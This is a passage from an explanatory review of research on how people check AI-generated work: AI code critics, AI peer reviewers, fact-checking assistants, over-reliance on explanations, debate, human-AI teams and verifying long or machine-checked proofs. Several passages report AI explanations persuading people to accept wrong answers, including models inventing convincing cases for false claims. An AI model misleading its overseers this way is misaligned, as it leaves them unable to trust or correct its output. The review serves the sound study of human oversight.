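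AI critics in 2026 still miss many flaws in difficult material. In the study by Shen and colleagues, critics accepted 45% of the wrong patches even in the best settings. If a critic detects 55% of flaws and the person again rejects 5% of its correct comments, the person would have to find only about 6% of the flaws the critic missed to make up for those rejections. The patches were especially deceptive because all had passed the usual tests. The stronger tests may also have been too strict, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the test checked.

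False alarms also matter when most of the work is good. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong patches (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%), counting each review separately. By the researchers' count, about one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests is wrong. At these rates, reviewers given 600 such patches would reject about 41 of the 100 wrong ones and 43 of the 500 correct ones. Only about half of the rejections would be justified, and a person would have to find out which. The critiques cost about nine cents per review with the largest model, so most of the cost is in checking them.

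The best evidence about longer work comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers averaged 8,800 words, and most came with supplementary files and code. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and three AI models.

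| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct points were important. They could make at most five points per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. The limit probably raised the AI averages, because a reviewer restricted to five points can leave out the weaker ones.

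People and models noticed different things. Of the models' points, 26% appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. But the three models together covered only 59% of the human points that the scientists rated as correct, significant and well supported. Adding a second model helps less than adding a second person, because AI reviewers repeat each other more often. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues compared, and two human reviewers did so in 3%. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) likewise reports diminishing returns from repeated AI readings of the same code.

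Many of the models' mistakes were ones an expert can catch. In 37 comments, the scientists complained that a model had said something was missing from a paper when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for the correction. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the models did not know what was normal in the field. In reviewing a particle physics paper, GPT-5.2 asked for analysis details that researchers at CERN ordinarily keep internal. A physicist can dismiss that request immediately, but a general rater might well accept it.

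The models were more thorough with tedious checks, such as comparing the submitted code with the paper. One scientist admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long.

Even experts find it hard to tell which criticisms are wrong. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, so the scientists would often have agreed by chance, and κ, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers, but did not test whether reading an AI review helps a scientist write a better one.

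The study's follow-up benchmark suggests that making more points need not mean a larger share of bad ones. With a limit of five points per paper, GPT-5.4 covered 27% of the strong human points, and 94% of its points were good. With a limit of 15, it covered 42%, and 95% of its points were good. Another tool, which used Claude Opus 4.7 without a limit, made 19 points per paper and covered 41%, but only 58% of its points were good. A long list does not guarantee a complete review, since both longer lists missed more than half of the strong human points. These results were judged by a model, and the tools differed in other ways.

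### AI comments in everyday code review

Developers now routinely work with AI critiques, and most like the results. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse. On speed, 68% said their reviews had become faster and 11% said they had become slower.

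The same survey recorded plenty of complaints. These are the shares of developers who met each problem at least half the time:

| Problem with AI review | Developers |
|---|---|
| The comments missed important issues | 54% |
| The comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| The developer worried that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient | 46% |
| The author of the code did not engage with the comments | 45% |
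| The comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| The comments were inaccurate | 35% |

Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than those who did not, perhaps because people with heavy workloads are more likely to turn to AI. One interviewee had seen authors introduce new problems by following comments that sounded sensible but made no sense. The survey measured opinions, not detection rates, and the programmers and file-order reviewers described earlier were often wrong about how well they had checked.

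Records of real projects also show that people ignore many AI comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI agents and 56.5% of those suggested by people. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Some of the ignored comments may have been correct, since authors may skip trivial ones or find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. But authors who expect most AI comments to be useless may stop reading them, including the important ones.

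Extra material meant for someone else can also slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which a model wrote code to fix the problems that reviewers had pointed out. The fixes were for the code's author, but reviewers who saw them felt responsible for checking them too, and reviews took longer. The delay disappeared when Meta hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

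*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such a trial should also vary when the reviewer sees the critique. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing it only after reviewers have written their own comments, so that it can't narrow what they look for. This would not save time, but it would keep the person's findings independent of the model's. That could help reviewers like the developers in Newman's survey, who had no helpful strategy of their own against over-reliance. For the bus report, a rater could write down their doubts, then open the critique and add the 204 buses if they had missed them.

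## Should an assistant show its evidence, its reasoning or its verdict?

A critique usually points to a passage, argues about it and passes judgement. An assistant can also do each of these separately. For a claim about what electric buses cost to run, it could show the rater a quotation from an operator's accounts, explain how the quotation bears on the claim, or just mark the claim as accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compares these options in a series of experiments at Google DeepMind.

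### Sending uncertain cases to people

Crowd workers, who could search the web, judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers discarded attempts with formatting errors and took the most common verdict among the rest. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining attempts called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

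The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' majority vote for these sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the others. This produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the assistant alone and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

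Routing by confidence works only if the assistant's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, and if people don't find the same cases equally hard. It also gives people no chance to correct the assistant's confident mistakes. Judging from the figures, the assistant was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so even perfect raters could not have raised the combined accuracy above 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

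### Ten versions of one experiment

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences on which it was least reliable. They divided new sessions among ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output:

- One group saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations selected as evidence.
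- Six saw various combinations that included the assistant's reasoning, verdicts or confidence.
- One saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
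| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. A caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only the 67.3% in its appendix fits the other two columns.

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained the most when the assistant was right and lost the most when it was wrong, so their overall improvement was small and could be due to chance. Evidence was the only aid that helped when the assistant was right without doing harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be relevant even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who hasn't seen that conclusion can draw a better one. Selecting the quotations seems to matter, because raters who saw only the search results did hardly better than unaided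 raters (68.7%).

The overall benefit of evidence is less certain than the pattern in the table. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared each of nine aids against no assistance. If none of the aids worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Every aid also slowed raters, and those who saw only search results took the longest.

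### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues opened the evidence version to everyone who had taken part before, to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. This brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% for the earlier combination with unaided raters.

However, some of the raters behind the 91.3% had already practised the task. In a third wave of experiments, the researchers tested practised raters with and without help. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. The two-point advantage over the first wave therefore probably came mostly from practice, although the researchers also collected fewer ratings per sentence in the third wave.

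On the uncertain sentences, individual raters in the third wave were right 74.1% of the time without help, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence scores, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters (p = 0.004). As people improve, they make fewer mistakes that an assistant's good advice could correct, and its bad advice can mislead them in more cases they would have judged correctly. A company that tests an aid on new raters should test it again once they have some experience.

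### Trials with other assistants

Two other experiments found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge claims that others had written to be hard to check. Some saw passages from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, an old model that was right about 78% of the claims. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, and 30% of the facts were wrong. The participants received the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or a model's explanation.

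| Share of correct judgements | No assistance | Passages | Explanation with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, explanation right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Irons and colleagues, extracted answer right | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Irons and colleagues, extracted answer wrong | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The figures for Irons and colleagues are calculated from their published rates of accuracy and acceptance. "No assistance" means the claim alone in the first study and the full article in the second.

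Explanations saved the most time. In the study by Si and colleagues, people took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages. In the later study, people took 25 seconds with an explanation, 33 with passages and 46 with the full article. But people who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only 70% were right.

That experiment probably shows explanations at their worst, because the model was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer. People with passages seemed to do worse than people with the full text when the answer was a list or a summary that drew on several parts of the article, though this could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check such an answer.

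Showing an explanation alongside the evidence may make people less accurate when the explanation is wrong. In a study by Si and colleagues, people shown both passages and an explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people shown only the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the size of the difference in accuracy is very uncertain.

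A larger trial was more favourable to explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, with two evidence documents they could open with a click on the same screen. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts, and neither of the two kinds of explanation tested changed this rate significantly. However, 83% of those given no explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those given each kind.

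Explanations may have done no measurable harm here because of where the evidence was placed. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. An assistant that shows its reasoning could therefore put the quotations beside it, although people will probably read fewer quotations than they would without the reasoning.

### Over-reliance as a choice about effort

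People who accept a wrong verdict aren't necessarily gullible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile for the rater if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the assistant is wrong, L is what a missed error costs the rater, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a missed error costs a rater the equivalent of 20 minutes' work. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check is worth up to two minutes. If a better assistant is wrong only 2% of the time, it is worth 24 seconds. A more accurate assistant can therefore make people less likely to catch the errors that remain. For a contractor who never hears about missed errors, L may be close to zero, even if the errors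 are very expensive for the employer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), where solving the maze unaided took much more work than checking the route for a wall. Over-reliance was also lower when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted route rather than a written list of turns.

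By this account, an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier. Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify the answer. They add that for most tasks, no explanation makes verification easy. A highlighted route contains everything needed to check it, but someone who reads a paragraph on why a sentence about vitamin C is accurate still has to find out whether the sources support it. A direct quotation from the source removes some of that work.

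Paying for accuracy raises L, and it reduced over-reliance in the maze studies. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. Perhaps the bonus was too small to justify the work, or perhaps the raters tried harder but couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong, whereas anyone who checks a maze path carefully will find a wall that blocks it.

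### Deciding first

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

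| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Decide first, ask or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three methods clearly reduced over-reliance, but people without any AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset the gain from reduced over-reliance. The methods are therefore more useful when wrongly accepting the AI's answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, such as when a city is about to sign a contract for buses.

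The study found no significant difference between the three methods, so it doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs where they did better when it was wrong, so raters who can choose their own tools may well choose ones that make them less careful.

### Two opposed arguments

In a debate, one AI argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person judges between them. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes. In one of the first tests with people, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took arguments written by people who knew a long text and showed them to people who hadn't read all of it. The arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*,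 Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that a second round of counter-arguments did not help either.

Showing people arguments for both sides seems to reduce over-reliance. When Si and colleagues did this, people were right 56% of the time on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, up from 35%. But on claims where it was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because GPT-3.5 could invent a convincing case for a false claim. In Jain and colleagues' study, the two-sided version didn't help raters when the assistant was right or harm them when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other version, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue for a chosen side.

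More recent results for debate are better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after AI assistance. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a discussion with a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports a benefit for people. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its accuracy went from 85% to 79% after a debate, so model judges are a poor substitute for people in tests of debate.

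These experiments differ in the topics, the debaters and what the judges already believed, so it isn't clear why some debates helped. People often have firm views about COVID-19 that a debate may make them reconsider, but a rater usually has no such view about the cost of a bus fleet.

### Does the team do better than the AI alone?

Most of these experiments compare people who have an assistant with people who don't. An employer also needs to know whether the assistant would do better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was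 better alone (g = −0.23).

When people were better than the AI alone, human-AI teams beat both partners (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the teams did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One study in the analysis tested both situations with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

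Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. The results of Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because such aids help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, which can leave the average almost unchanged.

The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found similar results. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, although they may also have differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, with only small checks by the researchers, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

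Routing by confidence is one way to divide the work that gives people the cases where they are better than the AI, which is where the 2024 analysis found that teams succeed. But a newer model than Gemini 1.5 Pro would probably leave fewer sentences on which ordinary raters could improve, so an employer would have to measure again where people still have an advantage.

### From sentences to reports

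Routing could make it practical to check a long report sentence by sentence. Raters in the ten-group comparison checked about 14 sentences an hour, so one person would need about 42 hours to check a 600-sentence report. If that person checked only the sentences the assistant was uncertain about, and those made up 15% of the report as they did in the study, the work would take about six hours.

But the raters judged single sentences, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to whole reports. People do miss errors in longer answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. The annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose correctly in 77% of the rest. The study did not test an aid for the annotators.

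Checking each sentence against outside sources could also miss the mismatch between the two fleet sizes in the bus report, because each might pass on its own. The assistant could then be confident, and correct, about both sentences, so a rater wouldn't see either one. Both fleet sizes might also pass if the assistant provided links to the source data.

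## What helps a reader check a long proof?

Checking one sentence at a time works even less well for a mathematical proof than for a report, because each step depends on earlier ones. For example, whether "therefore x is even" is right depends on what the proof has established about x, perhaps ten pages earlier. But a reader can usually tell whether a step is valid by reasoning, without looking up outside facts.

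Most experiments on reading proofs come from mathematics education. They measure how well students understand a correct proof, not how well experts find the mistake in a wrong one. The evidence about experts comes mostly from 2026, when mathematicians had to referee many AI-written proofs. It consists of records of what they found, with no comparison group.

### How people read proofs

Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eyes of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read proofs. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reports that the students looked more at the algebra and less at the words around it, which often contain the logical claims. The mathematicians jumped between lines more often, in a pattern that suggests they were checking how one line follows from another.

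Students also tend to stop checking early. In a study by Weber, they rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some accepted an argument after finding a logical flaw in it. Some students also accept a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the theorem is that if n² is even, then n is even, but the proof shows that if n is even, then n² is even. Every line is correct, so a reader notices the fault only by comparing the proof with the theorem. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) cites a study in which some students missed a fault like this and later admitted that they had not read the theorem first.

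Mathematicians usually reject a proof with a gap, but they don't always agree on whether a gap is acceptable, even in fairly simple arguments. Two competent referees can therefore reach different verdicts even if neither has overlooked anything.

### Explaining each step to oneself

Hodds and colleagues suspected that many students can check a proof but don't read it thoroughly enough. They wrote a course in self-explanation, a method in which readers identify the main idea of each line and explain it using earlier lines or things they already know. In about 20 minutes, the course demonstrates the method on one proof and lets students practise on another, without feedback.

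In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics students to take the course or read a text about the history of right-angled triangles. All the students then studied a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, commenting aloud on each line. With the proof still in front of them, they answered 14 questions, for example about what justifies a particular line. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2. This 4-point difference is 0.95 standard deviations, so a typical trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones. It is also larger than the 2.9-point difference between third-year and first-year students.

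The trained students gave about twice as many real explanations while reading (11.5 on average, compared with 5.8). The untrained students also had to comment on every line, but more of their comments were like "OK, this makes sense". So an employer who just requires raters to comment on each step probably won't get the same benefit.

A second experiment tracked the eyes of 28 students as they read two proofs. Between the proofs, some students took the course and the others read the history text. The trained students scored 7.6 out of 10 on the second proof, and the others scored 5.6. They also looked at each spot for longer, which is a sign of mental effort, and moved their eyes between lines more often, as mathematicians do.

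In the third experiment, 107 first-year students in ordinary lectures each spent 15 minutes working alone through a booklet on either self-explanation or time management. The self-explanation group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later. An employer who gives raters a booklet would probably see an effect closer to these than to the 0.95 found in the laboratory.

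All these proofs were short and correct, and none of the tests involved finding a mistake. A reader who tries to explain why a line follows should be more likely to notice when it doesn't, but Hodds and colleagues did not test this. Mathematicians may also gain less than students, since they already compare lines. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites discouraging trials with reviewers of scientific papers, who found between a quarter and a third of the flaws planted in a manuscript and improved little with training.

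Self-explanation is a skill rather than an aid, but a form with a space for the reason behind each step could remind raters to use it. Raters would presumably benefit mainly from writing the reasons, as jurors did from writing notes.

### When someone else supplies the explanation

Alcock had earlier tried to help students by giving them ready-made explanations. An e-Proof presents a proof on a series of screens with a lecturer's recorded commentary. Each screen greys out part of the text and uses boxes and arrows to connect the lines being discussed. Readers then have less searching and comparing to do, which should help if limited working memory holds them back. Students liked it, with an average rating of 25.5 out of 32 in a survey of 38 students.

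Roy and colleagues gave 21 students an e-Proof and 28 students the same proof on paper. Everyone studied for 15 minutes, then took a test immediately and another two weeks later. The two groups did about equally well on the first test. By the second, the e-Proof group had dropped 2.8 points out of 18 and the print group 1.3 (p = 0.02). The groups' averages across both tests were nearly equal, so the e-Proof group must have started slightly ahead and finished slightly behind.

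To find out why, the researchers tracked the eyes of 34 students who read two ordinary proofs and then two e-Proofs. Comprehension was again similar. Judging by how long the students' eyes paused on each spot, e-Proofs did not reduce mental effort overall. But each pause averaged 287 milliseconds while the commentary was off, compared with 300 while it was playing and 301 for ordinary proofs. Roy and colleagues suggest that readers concentrated on following the commentary and did less to connect the proof with what they already knew. The difference is only about 5%, though, and lines that someone has just explained may simply be easier to reread.

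Forgetting matters less for a rater who gives a verdict the same day than for a student with a later exam. The lack of a clear gain on the first test is more worrying, because the lecturer had worked hard to explain a correct proof. A model that explains its own wrong proof could mislead readers by giving a fluent reason for the faulty step. In the fact-checking experiments, explanations like that led people to accept wrong answers.

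One compromise is to let readers explain what they can first and offer help only where they get stuck. Hodds and colleagues mention that Renkl developed such a method for teaching in 2002. A rater could mark the steps they can't justify and ask the model about only those. The marks would also show where the proof is hard to follow, which is useful even if the model's answers are convincing.

### Proofs in levels

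An author can also rearrange a proof so that it is easier to survey. In 1983, Leron proposed structured proofs, which give the main ideas at the top level and the details of each step at the levels below. The top level of the proof about primes might look like this:

1. Suppose that only finitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.
2. Build a number M that also leaves a remainder of 3, but that none of these primes divides.
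3. Then all prime factors of M leave a remainder of 1, so M does too, which is a contradiction.

This lets readers see why the proof needs M before they learn how to build it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later argued for a stricter version, in which every step has a number and its own proof, mainly because he thought it would make mistakes easier to spot.

Fuller and colleagues tested structured proofs on students in 2011. Hodds and colleagues report that students who read them summarised the key ideas better than students who read ordinary proofs. They did slightly worse on other questions, but that difference could be due to chance. One plausible reason the format might not help with details is that it moves some claims away from the facts that support them. The trial measured comprehension, so it doesn't show whether Lamport was right about mistakes.

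The top level of a long AI-written proof would at least help a referee plan the work. It can't replace the lower levels, because a proof with a sensible plan can still fail at one inequality. A referee who reads only the top level has the same problem as someone who judges an agent's work from a summary of its approach.

### What referees found in AI-written proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved without publishing the solutions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe how about 30 mathematicians graded 39 AI-written solutions to ten such problems, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. Two or three experts in the field read each solution, which could be up to 12 pages long, without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution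 was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs.

Referees often complained that the solutions worked out the routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest steps. Some supported a key claim only with the phrase "standard arguments", and some cited papers that don't contain the result in question. A referee who divides time evenly across the pages will therefore spend most of it where mistakes are least likely. It would be better to first check the few steps the theorem really depends on, including every source they cite. If one of those steps fails, the referee can skip the rest. The burden of reading bad proofs has become important enough that, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), First Proof made it part of the evaluation in its third round in October.

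Another set of reviews concerns ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the written versions, including some they had worked on themselves. They found that no confirmed error remained in any of the main results, but the assessments differed in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each.

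Anyone who reads a proof through a conversion tool, or gives it to a model that does, should check an alleged error against the original before reporting it. In one chapter, a condition concerned the probability of failure, written as the symbol for success with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about success. A reviewer objected, which was reasonable because the altered formula had a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after someone looked at the original page.

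In another chapter, neither of two reviewers found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, an unresolved gap in the proof, and a missing explanation that a reader can supply. An employer would learn more from a grading form with these options than from a pass-or-fail form, on which a rater who checked every line and a rater who gave up on chapter 8 would both tick "pass" if they found nothing wrong.

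AI checkers now find mistakes that other reviews miss. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes OSVerify, which he counts among his own group's systems. One agent splits a proof into pieces and suggests possible errors, and another judges whether each error is imaginary, minor or substantial. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The mistakes were in the arguments, and the main conclusions survived revision.

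All eleven preprints contained a mistake, so they can't show how often OSVerify reports a mistake in a correct proof. Liu also reports a test on 59 wrong and 35 correct solutions to First Proof problems. When set to reject no more than 5% of the correct proofs (here, at most one), OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of 16 ordinary checks by the same model rejected 36%. The test used deliberately weak models, so current ones should do better. As with any critique, the reader must still be able to tell whether the alleged mistake is real.

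### Checking block by block

Splitting a proof into pieces is useful only if the checker of one piece knows what the other pieces have established. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, developed a format that makes this explicit. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks in ordinary language, and each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other. The checking then goes as follows:

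1. A model checks each block separately, taking the conclusions of the blocks it relies on as correct.
2. Another model collects the objections and decides which are serious enough to count.
3. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if it passes every time.

In one example, an early block shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later argument uses this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The block format puts the two statements next to each other, while in the original proof they are far enough apart that a reader may remember the first as roughly the second.

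Barkallah and colleagues compared this block-by-block method with a model that reads the whole proof at once. On 16 First Proof solutions with 24 known errors, the block method found 66% of the errors in a single run and the whole-proof method found 54%. That difference is about three errors, so it could be due to chance. With either method, about three quarters of the reported errors were real. On 200 competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, the block method found more of the mistakes, but roughly 40% were found by neither method.

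Rewriting the competition proofs helped even when the model read the new version in one pass, so part of the benefit comes from stating the premises, not from reading less at a time. These tests used only models as checkers, but there is good reason to think people would benefit too, since a block with its premises may fit into working memory when a twelve-page proof does not. A block also keeps a claim together with the facts it depends on, which a proof in levels may separate.

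The same format could expose the mismatch in the bus report. The block that calculates the total cost would have to include the number of buses it covers and the source of that number. If the source given is page 4, the reader sees 240 and 204 side by side. Scoring each sentence separately doesn't achieve this, because a sentence doesn't have to include what it depends on.

The weakness of this method is that a model can misstate a premise or quietly repair a faulty step when it rewrites the proof into blocks, and the checker then approves an argument the author never made. Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct discrepancies. A person who uses the blocks should at least compare the premises and conclusions of the most important ones with the original.

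### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

Lean extends block-by-block checking to every step of a formal proof, using a small program that works however long the proof is. According to Liu, Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and released it as a Lean formalisation, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. That is more than anyone could read, but readers can rely on Lean to know that the steps are valid. They still have to check whether the formal statement and the definitions it uses match what the author meant.

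A project on the Vlasov equation, which describes the average motion of a very large number of particles, shows how this can go wrong. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, directed an AI agent that wrote the Lean code. Part of the work was to define a weak solution. Roughly, a distribution of particles f that changes over time is a weak solution if, for every function φ in a certain class of test functions,

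rate of change of the average of φ = average of Aφ

where both averages are over the particles that f describes, and Aφ is an expression made from the derivatives of φ. Each test function is like one question put to f, and a real solution has to get all of them right.

As Gusev and Bernal Neira explain, the class of test functions in the Lean version mistakenly contained only the zero function. If φ is zero everywhere, the averages of φ and Aφ are always zero. The equation becomes 0 = 0, and every f satisfies it, including ones unrelated to the motion of particles. A theorem that some f is a weak solution is then true but worthless. Lean correctly accepted the proof because it established the statement as written. A person noticed the problem when reading the code.

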